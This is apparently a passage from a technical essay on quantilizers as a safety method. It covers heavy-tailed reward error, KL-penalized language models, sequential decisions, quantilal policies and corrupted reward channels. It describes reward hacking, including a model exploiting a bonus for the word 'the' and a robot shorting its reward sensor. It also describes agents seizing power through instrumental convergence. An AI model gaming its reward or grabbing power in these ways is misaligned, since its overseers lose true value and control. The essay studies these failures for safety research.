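Suppose the score is the sum of true value V and error c, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. V accounts for four-fifths of the score's variance, so on average it makes up four-fifths of any gain in score, however narrow the quantile. A 0.01-quantilizer has an average score of about 6.0, of which 4.8 is true value and 1.2 is error. At one in a million, the average score is 11.1, of which 8.9 is true value. The error keeps growing, but true value grows four times as fast, so in this case a narrower quantile is always better.

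Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They assume that true value has no upper limit and that the error has a very light tail, meaning that as t rises, the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected actions grows without limit as the threshold rises. This happens because an action with one more point of true value can reach the threshold with one point less of error, and when errors are already extreme, the smaller error is far more likely.

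A heavy tail reverses the result. As a crude example, suppose true value is normal as before, but a scoring fault adds 1,000 points to one plan in 10,000, regardless of merit. A 0.01-quantilizer picks a plan with a faulty score 1 per cent of the time, and its average true value is about 5.3. At q = 0.001 the average rises to about 6.1, even though a tenth of the chosen plans have faulty scores. At q = 0.0001 every chosen plan has a faulty score. These plans are no better than average, so the true value falls back to zero.

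Kwa and colleagues prove, for smooth distributions, that if the error has a heavy tail and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the selected actions returns to γ's average as t rises. Their proof sorts the ways of reaching a very high score by true value. An extremely high true value is much rarer than an extreme error, because its tail is lighter. A moderately high true value combined with a moderately high error requires two unusual events, and with heavy tails one very unusual event is likelier. Very low true values are too rare to matter. Most very high scores therefore come from an ordinary true value with a huge error. The error's tail is so flat that a few points of true value hardly change the odds of passing the threshold, so selection stops favouring good actions.

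The outcome is a return to average rather than a disaster. The earlier forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* took the word "catastrophic" from "catastrophic forgetting", as its writers explained in a comment. In catastrophic forgetting, a neural network loses a skill completely but does not become much worse than random at it. Under the post's assumptions, true value can't go to minus infinity. Its writers thought the case where pursuing one goal damages another was already well understood, and found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when error and value are unrelated.

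A large hidden cost therefore does not always mean actual harm. In the example of the faulty scores, the hidden cost of the narrowest quantile is about 1,000 per action, yet nobody is worse off than under imitation, and only the optimization effort is wasted. By contrast, a plan that causes a market crash scores highly *because* of something harmful, so its error and its true value are linked. The k/q bound covers that case, but the independence theorems do not.

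Kwa and colleagues also ran simulations to find where true value stops rising. They drew up to 65,536 actions at a time and took the one with the highest score, which is roughly like quantilizing with q equal to one over the number of draws. When the error was normal, true value rose throughout. With two kinds of moderately heavy-tailed error, it rose at first and then declined, in most cases from somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws, so a quantile between about 0.01 and 0.001 captured most of the possible gain. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, true value never rose noticeably above zero. These results fit the forum post's practical advice to hold back if the error is heavy-tailed and to go "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed, though the second half of that advice is safe only if the error really is independent.

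### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues mainly study a different way of staying close to γ, the KL penalty that developers use when they train language models against a score. If the score has a heavy tail, a policy can get a very high average score while barely diverging from γ. It imitates γ nearly all the time and on rare occasions acts like an extremely narrow quantilizer. If true value has a light tail, the policy's average true value can't be much above γ's, despite the high score.

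Kwa and colleagues prove that the construction also works for a language model that writes its answer one token (a piece of a word) at a time and receives a score for the finished text. By contrast, they prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They add that the useless high-scoring policies are one family among many, and that what a model actually learns depends on how its training goes.

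They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, which score text in place of a human judge. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

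Ordinary sampling seldom reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that string 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A quantilizer that narrowed q to about one in 630,000 would have the same divergence, but if scores were normally distributed, it would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. For these models, rare strings with extremely high scores do not seem to be the problem, though the search covered only a small fraction of the possible strings.

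Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality declines when a language model optimizes a reward model hard enough. This shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, since text may earn an undeserved score through features that people dislike.

The paper gives an example in which dependence between the score's error and true value limits the gain from a narrower quantile, even with light tails and a score that is right on average at every level of true value. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score's error has a standard deviation of 2 for actions whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and the score is exact for all others. Almost all the highest scores then come from that middle group. The paper says the average true value approaches 0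 as the quantile narrows. The limit should be 1, because actions at the top edge of the group need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, the average true value does not keep rising as the quantile narrows.

Kwa and colleagues also produced the heavy-tailed failure deliberately. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on the sum of a reward model's score and a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy score passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards to a fixed range would have prevented this. But clipping can cause other problems. For example, it can make a trading program's penalty for a ruinous loss the same as its penalty for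 a large one.

Compressing the score into a narrower range doesn't change how a quantilizer behaves if the ranking of actions stays the same, so shortening the score's tail can't correct a faulty score.

### The cost of sampling

A machine can quantilize by drawing actions from γ and discarding every one that scores below the threshold. On average it needs 1/q draws to find one that passes, which is ten at q = 0.1 and a million at q = 0.000001. It also has to find the threshold, which takes many more draws the first time. If scores are normally distributed, going from q = 0.001 to q = 0.000001 takes a thousand times as much computing per action and adds about 1.6 standard deviations to the average score.

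The return is lower still when measured in bits. Picking one option out of 1/q takes log2(1/q) bits, so a 0.1-quantilizer applies about 3.3 bits of selection, a 0.001-quantilizer about 10, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer about 20. Each further bit doubles the computation required. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that draws from a language model and concludes that it uses too much computation for so few bits. Developers would probably get more capability for the same money from a larger model or a longer training run.

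One reply to Jermyn's post suggests reducing the computation by quantilizing once to produce a set of filtered examples, then training a second model to imitate them. That model could produce an action in a single draw. The process could be repeated by training a model on the top tenth of γ's actions, then doing the same twice more, each time starting from the newest model's actions. If each model imitated its examples perfectly, the result would be a 0.001-quantilizer, and no stage would need more than about ten draws for each example it kept. But the limit on the expected cost would still be 1,000k, the same as if the machine had made a thousand draws directly from γ, and imperfect imitation could add to the risk.

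Jermyn's larger complaint is that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the same extent that it is more powerful. A narrow quantile of a model trained on human writing may pick out the work of a biologist more able than any now living, or of an ordinary one on the best day of their career, and more able people can do more damage. The limit on cost does rise whenever q falls, but that doesn't necessarily make the exchange a bad one. In the example with the three kinds of plan, the 0.1-quantilizer has ten times the hidden cost of imitation but still three times the true value. According to the reply that suggested retraining, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems without such a base model, provided that γ is safe to begin with and the task doesn't need a very narrow quantile.

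The proof of the guarantee needs an upper limit only on the average hidden cost under γ. A commenter on the same post mistakenly wrote that the guarantee fails unless every action's hidden cost has a limit. Jermyn replied that he doubted useful limits on the cost exist, and this doubt also applies to the average.

### A few bits of choice

A q-quantilizer does about as well as an optimizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. If a machine draws 1,024 plans from γ and numbers them, a powerful optimizer that can only name one of the numbers outputs 10 bits. If it picks the plan with the highest U, the result is close to that of a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024.

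The two are also equally safe, at least as measured by the bound. The optimizer can choose only plans on the list, and the chance that a given plan appears among N draws is at most N times its probability under γ, so no plan's probability ratio can exceed N. This holds for any goal, so even an optimizer whose goal was to do harm would have an expected hidden cost of at most 1,024k, provided that it could not influence the list and could affect the world only through its choice of plan.

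A system limited to 10 bits can still be useful, depending on what the bits select from, though such a limit may sound either useless or not very reassuring. If a humanoid robot is supposed to make coffee and γ consists of random commands to its motors, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor. Getting coffee would then require an extremely small q, which places almost no limit on the hidden cost. If γ instead consists of people's attempts to steer the robot with a joystick, and they succeed half the time, the top quarter of their attempts all produce coffee. Selecting that quarter takes only 2 bits, so nearly all of the skill and safety comes from the people's behaviour.

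Designers can use the same reasoning to decide when quantilizing is worth trying. If γ produces a good enough plan one time in a hundred, finding one takes about 7 bits, and the limit on cost is 100 times k. If the task needs a plan that γ produces one time in 10^12, finding one takes 40 bits and a trillion draws, and k must be small enough that a trillion times k is still acceptable.

### Targeted impact

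Taylor's paper proposes "targeted impact", which might give a quantilizer much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in risk. As MIRI summarizes the proposal, the quantilizer could have a low impact within a restricted domain that its designers specify, without having a low impact overall.

Jermyn could not see how it works. The condition at the end of Taylor's argument seemed to him identical to the one for an ordinary quantilizer, so the algorithm would be the same. He said he was probably missing something and asked readers where the improvement came from. The replies to his post discuss other matters and do not answer his question.

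The optimality result gives some support to his doubt, because without further knowledge of c no rule can score higher under the same limit on cost. The same ceiling applies to the benefit. If true value is never negative, a q-quantilizer's average true value can't exceed 1/q times γ's. A quantilizer that gains a great deal while risking little must therefore rely on some further fact about where the hidden costs lie. Restricting attention to one domain could supply such a fact. If the designers of a trading program had grounds to believe that its effects on other people's savings were unrelated to its profits, a narrower quantile would not increase the expected harm to those savings. But this conclusion depends on the belief about savings, and the designers would need separate evidence for it.

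## Quantilizing many decisions in a row

The k/q limit applies to a single draw from γ. But a trading program places orders all day, so its designers have to decide what counts as one action. The program could quantilize each order separately, but then the risk multiplies with each decision. It could instead draw a plan for the whole day at once, but that gives up most of the gain. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper shows ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games.

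### How the ratios multiply

Suppose an agent makes T decisions and q-quantilizes each one. Every action it takes is at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply as well:

Q(a₁, …, a_T) / γ(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (1/q)^T

At q = 0.1 the cap is 10 for one decision, 10 billion for ten decisions and 10^100 for a hundred. The bound on expected cost grows at the same rate, so after a few dozen decisions it is too loose to be useful.

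A series of individually ordinary actions can produce the worst case. Suppose a market crashes only if a trader places ten aggressive orders in a row, and people place an aggressive order one time in ten. If they choose each order independently, a run of ten orders causes a crash one time in 10 billion. But if aggressive orders always have the highest scores, a program that 0.1-quantilizes each order will place ten in a row every time.

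Taylor's 2015 post gives an example with two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Under γ, both numbers are independent and uniformly random. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names at least 0.875 in both games. Under γ, this happens only 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time. If all the hidden cost lies on such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times γ's.

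An agent that quantilizes the two games together ranks pairs by their total score and keeps the best eighth. These are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, including uneven ones such as 0.6 and 0.95. By the one-shot bound, the agent's expected cost is at most 8 times the expected cost under γ, no matter which pairs are costly.

The joint agent scores lower, with an average total of about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1 for γ. It still gets about three-quarters of the gain over γ, with an eighth of the worst-case cost. If the designers accepted a factor of 64, they could quantilize the pair at q = 1/64 and average about 1.88, slightly more than with separate quantilizing. This follows from the optimality result for single decisions, with the pair treated as one action.

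### The price of quantilizing whole plans

The joint agent keeps three-quarters of the gain because there are only two games. Over many decisions it keeps much less. Suppose each of T independent decisions has a normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √T, because good and bad decisions partly cancel. The best tenth of plans beat the average plan by 1.76 × √T on average, or 1.76/√T per decision. For a hundred decisions, the gain is 0.18 standard deviations per decision.

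Designers could also keep the overall cap at 10 by quantilizing each decision very mildly. With a hundred decisions, each q would have to be about 0.977, so the agent would discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of actions each time.

| Method, for 100 decisions | Gain per decision, in standard deviations | Cap on the ratio for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilize each decision | 1.76 | 10^100 |
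| 0.1-quantilize the whole plan | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.977-quantilize each decision | 0.055 | 10 |

Quantilizing the whole plan is about three times as good as the mild version, but gaining 1.76 per decision that way would require a q of about 10^−68. The limit on cost would then be 10^68 times γ's cost, and sampling would take about 10^68 draws.

The hidden cost of γ also builds up over a long plan. If each decision under γ has an expected hidden cost of k, the whole plan has an expected hidden cost of Tk, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10Tk. Its extra cost over imitation can grow in proportion to T, while its gain grows only in proportion to √T. With k at 0.01 standard deviations, the 0.1-quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation for up to about 380 decisions. For longer plans, the designers would need a wider quantile to improve on imitation's guarantee.

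Long tasks cause another problem, because γ rarely completes them by ordinary means. In *The murderous shortcut*, Kwa (2024) argues that a quantilizer isn't enough when most successful plans for a task are unsafe. The reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power. He models this with a game in which an agent builds a Lego tower and becomes more likely to take an unwanted action that increases its power as the task gets longer.

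A simplified version with invented numbers makes the effect clear. Suppose γ places each brick correctly half the time, and one plan in a million begins by overpowering anyone who might interfere, after which the tower always gets built. A quantilizer narrow enough to keep only successful plans then behaves as follows:

| Bricks | Chance that γ succeeds without the shortcut | Share of successful plans that use the shortcut |
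|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 51% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra brick halves the chance of honest success, while the chance of taking the shortcut stays the same. The bound still holds for the 30-brick tower, but q has to be about one in a million, so the bound allows any probability of taking the shortcut, up to 1.

### When costs simply add up

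Separate quantilizing looks much safer if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of a cost for each decision:

c(a₁, …, a_T) = c(a₁) + … + c(a_T)

Expected values add, so each decision can be considered alone. Each has an expected cost of at most k/q, so the total over T decisions is at most Tk/q. Since γ's total is Tk, the quantilizer's expected cost is again at most 1/q times γ's, however many decisions there are. In the example with k = 0.01, 0.1-quantilizing each decision separately gains 1.76 standard deviations per decision and adds at most 0.09 per decision to the expected hidden cost, even over a million decisions.

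Taylor's two games violate the assumption of additive costs, because the cost falls only on pairs in which both numbers are high. The cost of naming 0.9 in one game therefore depends on the number named in the other. If the costs were additive, quantilizing each game separately could cost at most 8 times as much as γ.

But Taylor also warns that assuming additive costs may be dangerous. In her example, a trading AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and γ gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the orders in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale, and runs the file as a program after a million orders. The AI's orders could spell out the source code of a hostile AI.

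Each order had a probability of one half under the base distribution, so its probability ratio is at most 2. Under the additive assumption, this trader's cost is therefore at most twice that of a trader who places orders at random. Yet random orders would produce any particular sequence of a million bits only about one time in 10^301,030. All of the harm comes from the pattern of orders, which an additive cost function cannot represent.

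Taylor points out that quantilizing each order separately would not lead to this outcome. The orders would follow the scores, and share prices have no connection to the source code of a hostile AI. The example shows a problem with the assumption, under which a trader that deliberately chose its orders to write the program would also be acceptable. More ordinary patterns could matter more in practice. For instance, a thousand modest purchases can corner a market, and the scores of the separate orders may well favour that harmful pattern.

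Taylor asked whether some condition on costs would permit separate quantilizing while ruling out the trader that writes programs. One possible condition is that the cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m decisions. Quantilizing each decision separately then multiplies the expected cost by at most (1/q)^m. If harm can come from pairs of orders but not from larger groups, m is 2, and a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 100 times the expected cost of γ. The designers would have to justify their choice of m, and in Taylor's example m is a million.

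### Quantilal control

In most tasks an early action changes the situations that come later, and the additive argument leaves this out. An agent that keeps choosing unusually high-scoring actions may soon reach a situation that people seldom reach, where the average cost of people's actions is a poor guide. In two posts in April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy addressed this by applying quantilizing to finite Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, and the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Each state has a reward, which serves as the proxy score U, and later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. The agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

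The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty on each state. The penalties are never negative, and their average is at most k under a base policy, which takes the place of γ. As in the one-shot case, the agent looks for the policy with the best guarantee against an adversary, who here puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. The guarantee is therefore

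average U − k × (largest ratio of time shares)

where the ratio for a state is the share of time the new policy spends there divided by the share the base policy spends there, with later steps counting for less in both. Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it makes this guarantee as high as possible.

Suppose a delivery robot can move freely between a depot (reward 0), the main roads (reward 0.5) and a shortcut (reward 1). Under the base policy, it spends 50 per cent of its time at the depot, 40 per cent on the main roads and 10 per cent on the shortcut. Suppose also that k is 0.06.

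| Policy | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Always the main roads | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Always the shortcut | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 80% main roads, 20% shortcut | 0.6 | 2 | 0.48 |

The mixture has the best guarantee, and it is what a 0.5-quantilizer would choose if the three places were actions. In general the agent can't divide its time however it likes, because it may have to cross poor states to reach good ones. The rule is then no longer equivalent to keeping a top fraction of the states.

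This method accounts for risk that builds up over a series of steps. If the base policy reaches some state only after ten one-in-ten choices in a row, it spends at most about one ten-billionth of its time there. A policy that spent 1 per cent of its time in that state would have a ratio of about 100 million. The quantilal policy avoids the state unless k is tiny, but an agent that quantilized each step could reach it.

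Quantilal policies share several convenient properties with ordinary optimal ones. There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, because rewards and penalties depend only on how often the agent is in each state, and averaging its choices over different histories doesn't change those frequencies. If each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the previous step's, the policy doesn't need to depend on the time either. The guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards, the probabilities and the discount. If the base policy also depends only on the current state, the value approaches a limit as the agent discounts future rewards less.

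Quantilal policies lack some other properties of optimal policies. They generally need to randomize, as the robot's mixture illustrates, while optimal policies never do. A single optimal policy also works from every starting state, but the best quantilal policy can depend on where the agent starts, because the starting state affects how often the base policy visits each state.

Kosoy's first post gave an algorithm that computes the guaranteed value exactly and the policy as closely as desired. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then showed how to find an exact policy with a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, and a number G, the guaranteed value. The program makes G as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

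- The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the flow into it from the starting state and from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
- For every other state, G is at most the average reward minus k times that state's ratio.

Each constraint of the last kind represents an adversary who puts the whole penalty on one state. The algorithm gets the policy by dividing the time spent on each action in a state by the total time spent in that state. The computing time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, at least when the designers already know the transition probabilities and the base policy's behaviour.

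This approach still assumes that penalties add up over time, so designers must describe the states in enough detail to make that true. In Taylor's trading example, a state would have to include the contents of the file, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible files of the full length. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run. Kosoy's first post does not cover environments that the agent has to learn or those it can only partly observe, which it leaves for later work.

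### Rewards that are wrong in some states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that has to explore to find its rewards when some of the rewards it observes are false. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. The two differ in corrupt states. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets per step than an agent that knows which states are corrupt.

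No agent can do well if any state might be corrupt in any way. Every possible world has a mirror image with the same observed rewards but with high and low true rewards swapped. An agent behaves identically in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

They therefore add assumptions that favour the agent. Only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are common, in the sense that for any t between 0 and 1, at most a fraction t of the states have a true reward below t. Even then, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can suffer nearly the largest possible regret, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about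 the true reward can do just as badly. If it can't tell which states are corrupt, it still chooses the observed value that it expects to indicate the highest true reward, and a corrupt state may display that value.

Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, goes there and stays. This differs slightly from Taylor's rule, since the designers fix the threshold t instead of the fraction q, and the base distribution is uniform over states. The agent makes only one random choice, which determines everything it does afterwards, so the probability ratios do not multiply.

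Let f be the fraction of states that are corrupt. At least a fraction 1 − t of all states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most f/(1 − t). An honest state that passes has a true reward of at least t, and a corrupt one may have a true reward of zero. The average true reward is therefore at least

t × (1 − f/(1 − t))

This is highest when t = 1 − √f, which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)²

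If one state in a thousand is corrupt, t is about 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The agent picks a corrupt state at most 3.2 per cent of the time. The one-shot bound for catastrophes gives the same figure when the base probability is 0.001 and q is about 0.032.

Whether randomness helps an agent depends on what it randomizes over. ε-greedy, a common method in reinforcement learning, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action otherwise. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with one honest state, one corrupt state and many actions, all but one of which lead to the corrupt state. The best-looking action leads to the corrupt state, and a random action almost always does, so ε-greedy rarely reaches the honest one. A quantilizing agent that draws from states instead of actions has an even chance of choosing the honest state.

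The bound gets much weaker when an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Sampling from high-scoring policies may not help, because many different policies can get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues instead choose policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states, and give more weight to policies with larger groups. But an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one state, so the threshold has to be close to zero. They offer this version for theoretical purposes only, since it requires the agent to evaluate every possible policy.

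They tested the simpler agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The two comparison agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. One chose actions by the ε-greedy method, and the other used softmax, which picks actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps. Its last row gives the average for an even draw from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

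| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, t = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, t = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, t = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents did far better than the others and roughly as well as expected from an even draw. With one goal tile, all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they select the same two tiles and should give similar results. But at t = 0.8 the agent earned only 0.05, which suggests that it ended up on the corrupt tile about 95 per cent of the time instead of half. That gap is too large to be chance over 100 runs, so the program probably didn't carry out the rule exactly as defined. The regret bound doesn't apply to any of these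 grids, because most tiles are worth only 0.1 and good states are not common.

Individual runs also differed widely from the averages. With two or four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.45, because an agent that settles on one tile earns either about 0.9 or nothing for the rest of the run. Drawing a new state every day would even out the rewards, but it would be the worse choice if a single visit to a corrupt state could do permanent damage. An agent with a 3.2 per cent chance of picking a corrupt state each day would be more likely than not to pick one within 22 days.

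## What the base distribution must be like for the bound to help

The k/q bound compares a quantilizer with its base distribution, γ, so it guarantees safety only if γ is itself safe. To keep the expected hidden cost below some limit r, designers need a γ with k no higher than q · r. For a 0.01-quantilizer, γ must be a hundred times safer than the system they are prepared to run. Critics could therefore object that quantilizing only replaces the need for a trustworthy utility function with the need for a trustworthy base distribution.

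*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. Jermyn wants a distribution that a machine can sample many times without ever producing a bad output, but he says in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that nobody knows how to write one down. MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer's behaviour depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution γ.

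A quantilizer can be safe even if γ is not. If every dangerous action under γ has a low score, the quantilizer drops them all. But designers who count on this are trusting U to rank dangerous actions low, when they chose quantilizing because they did not trust U. If they rely on the bound alone, whether the quantilizer is safe in absolute terms depends on how safe γ is.

### Harm that hidden benefits conceal

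The proof of the bound assumes that no action has a negative hidden cost. Without that assumption, a low average hidden cost under γ gives no protection. Suppose that, among the 100 equally likely plans, plan 100 has a hidden cost of 1,000 and plan 5 has a hidden cost of −1,000, meaning an unscored benefit. The two cancel under γ, so k is zero and the bound would seem to limit the expected hidden cost to zero. But the 0.1-quantilizer picks plan 100 one time in ten and never picks plan 5. Its expected hidden cost is 100, which leaves an expected true value of −4.5, compared with 50.5 for imitation.

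The bound does hold for gross hidden harm, which is γ's average hidden cost when every hidden benefit counts as zero. In this example the gross hidden harm is 10, so the bound is ten times that, or 100, which is exactly what the quantilizer loses. So γ needs low gross hidden harm, and good overall results are not evidence that it has this. A trading office might do no net harm because some staff spend unprofitable hours reporting faults in the exchange's software, which makes up for the reckless trades of others. A quantilizer that ranks actions by profit would keep the reckless trades and drop the fault reports.

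Taylor raised a more general version of this worry in 2015, based on the butterfly effect, in which small changes have large long-run consequences. Leaving for work five minutes late may change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Most ordinary actions might then turn out either very good or very bad, with the good and the bad roughly cancelling. The hidden harm of ordinary behaviour, before subtracting the benefits, would be enormous, and a quantilizer might keep most of the harm without the matching benefit. MIRI lists this kind of situation, where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, as one in which quantilizers do poorly.

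How serious this is depends on how much the system can predict. If nobody can foresee an action's remote effects, those effects can't influence its score, and the top tenth of actions will have the same mix of good and bad remote effects as the rest. Taylor was thinking of a superintelligent system that could tell which actions would turn out well.

The stock market offers a more modest example. Suppose people trade at random, and each trade either wins 100 from whoever is on the other side or loses 100 to them. On average, these trades do nobody else any harm. A program that can predict prices and 0.1-quantilizes the same trades for profit will choose only winning ones, each of which costs somebody 100. Every trade has an expected hidden cost of zero when judged by a trader who can't predict prices, but half of them have a hidden cost of 100 when judged by the program, so γ's gross hidden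 harm is 50. γ can therefore become more dangerous as the system that ranks its actions gets better at prediction, even if people behave exactly as before.

### What the range of hidden value allows

Carey sets a limit on net harm, calling demonstrations of a task k-adequate if their average hidden value is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it properly. Carey finds that the rule with the best guaranteed performance under this condition depends on how far hidden value can range.

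If hidden value has a ceiling, quantilizing has the best guarantee. Let b be the largest hidden benefit that any action can have. Adding b to every hidden cost makes them all zero or positive, with an average under γ of at most k + b. The quantilizer's average is then at most (k + b)/q, and subtracting b again gives

expected hidden cost ≤ k/q + b · (1 − q)/q

The second term is needed because plans can have hidden benefits, and it can be very large. With k at zero, b at 1,000 and q at 0.1, the limit is 9,000. The quantilizer reaches this limit if plan 100 has a hidden cost of 99,000 and each of the other 99 plans has a hidden benefit of 1,000. Using gross hidden harm gave a limit of only 100 in the earlier example, because that measure reflects the fact that just one plan had a hidden benefit.

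Suppose instead that hidden value can't fall below −C but has no ceiling. A quantilizer drops some actions, and in the worst case those are the ones with hidden benefits, while every action it keeps has a hidden value of −C. The dropped benefits can be large enough to keep the average hidden value under γ at −k, so the quantilizer guarantees only its expected U minus C. A maximizer risks the same loss but has a higher U, so its guarantee is better. Imitating γ guarantees γ's expected U minus k, because it drops no actions. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitation, so quantilizing is never the best choice here.

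If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating γ has any guarantee. Every other rule takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. A huge hidden cost on the first action and an offsetting benefit on the second can leave γ's average unchanged while making the rule's expected loss as large as you like. Even a 0.99-quantilizer over the hundred plans, which drops only plan 1, loses about 10,100 on average if plan 1 has a hidden benefit of a million and plan 2 a hidden cost of a million.

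The table gives the guaranteed true value for the hundred plans when k is 1.

| Range of hidden value | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 49.5 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Never below −20, no ceiling | 49.5 | 75.5 | 80 |
| Never below −1,000, no ceiling | 49.5 | −904.5 | −900 |
| No limit either way | 49.5 | none | none |

The last row is worrying because the actions of a very capable system could do enormous unforeseen good or harm. But quantilizers have no guarantee there only because Carey's condition limits net harm rather than gross harm. If designers can limit gross hidden harm, the 1/q bound holds whatever the range of hidden value, since unexpected benefits can only reduce the expected net harm. Designers therefore need evidence about γ that records harms separately from benefits, such as a log of accidents rather than a record of average profits.

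### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Suppose the designers will accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per action and want to use a q of 0.01. The bound then requires that γ cause a catastrophe at most one time in 100 million, or 10^−8. The obvious way to check this is to draw actions from γ and look for catastrophes among them. If the true rate were 10^−8, the chance of finding none in N draws would be

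(1 − 10^−8)^N ≈ e^(−N/10^8)

This falls to 5 per cent when N is 10^8 × ln 20, or about 300 million. The designers therefore need about that many draws without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that γ is safe enough. If one draw is catastrophic, they need about 470 million in total.

At ten minutes per plan, checking 300 million plans would take 50 million hours, or about 25,000 working years. Even then, a system that took a million actions, each with the full one-in-a-million risk, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

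A clean draw counts as evidence only if the reviewer would have recognized a catastrophe. If reviewers notice half of the catastrophic plans, the designers need twice as many draws. If reviewers always miss some kind of catastrophe, no number of draws is enough. The harm in some plans may become clear only when someone carries them out, which is not an acceptable way to test them.

Designers can save effort by testing the quantilizer's own choices, since they need only 3 million clean ones to show a risk below one in a million. This still takes 300 million draws from γ, but a machine can score them and discard 99 per cent, leaving people to check the rest. However, the result holds only for the U and q tested, whereas a verified γ could be used with any score, and the test doesn't use the k/q bound. Reviewers may also be most easily fooled by plans that score highly because of a fault in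 U.

Some methods can estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several of them on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The better ones used importance sampling, which samples from an altered distribution in which the rare event is more common, then weights each sample by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution.

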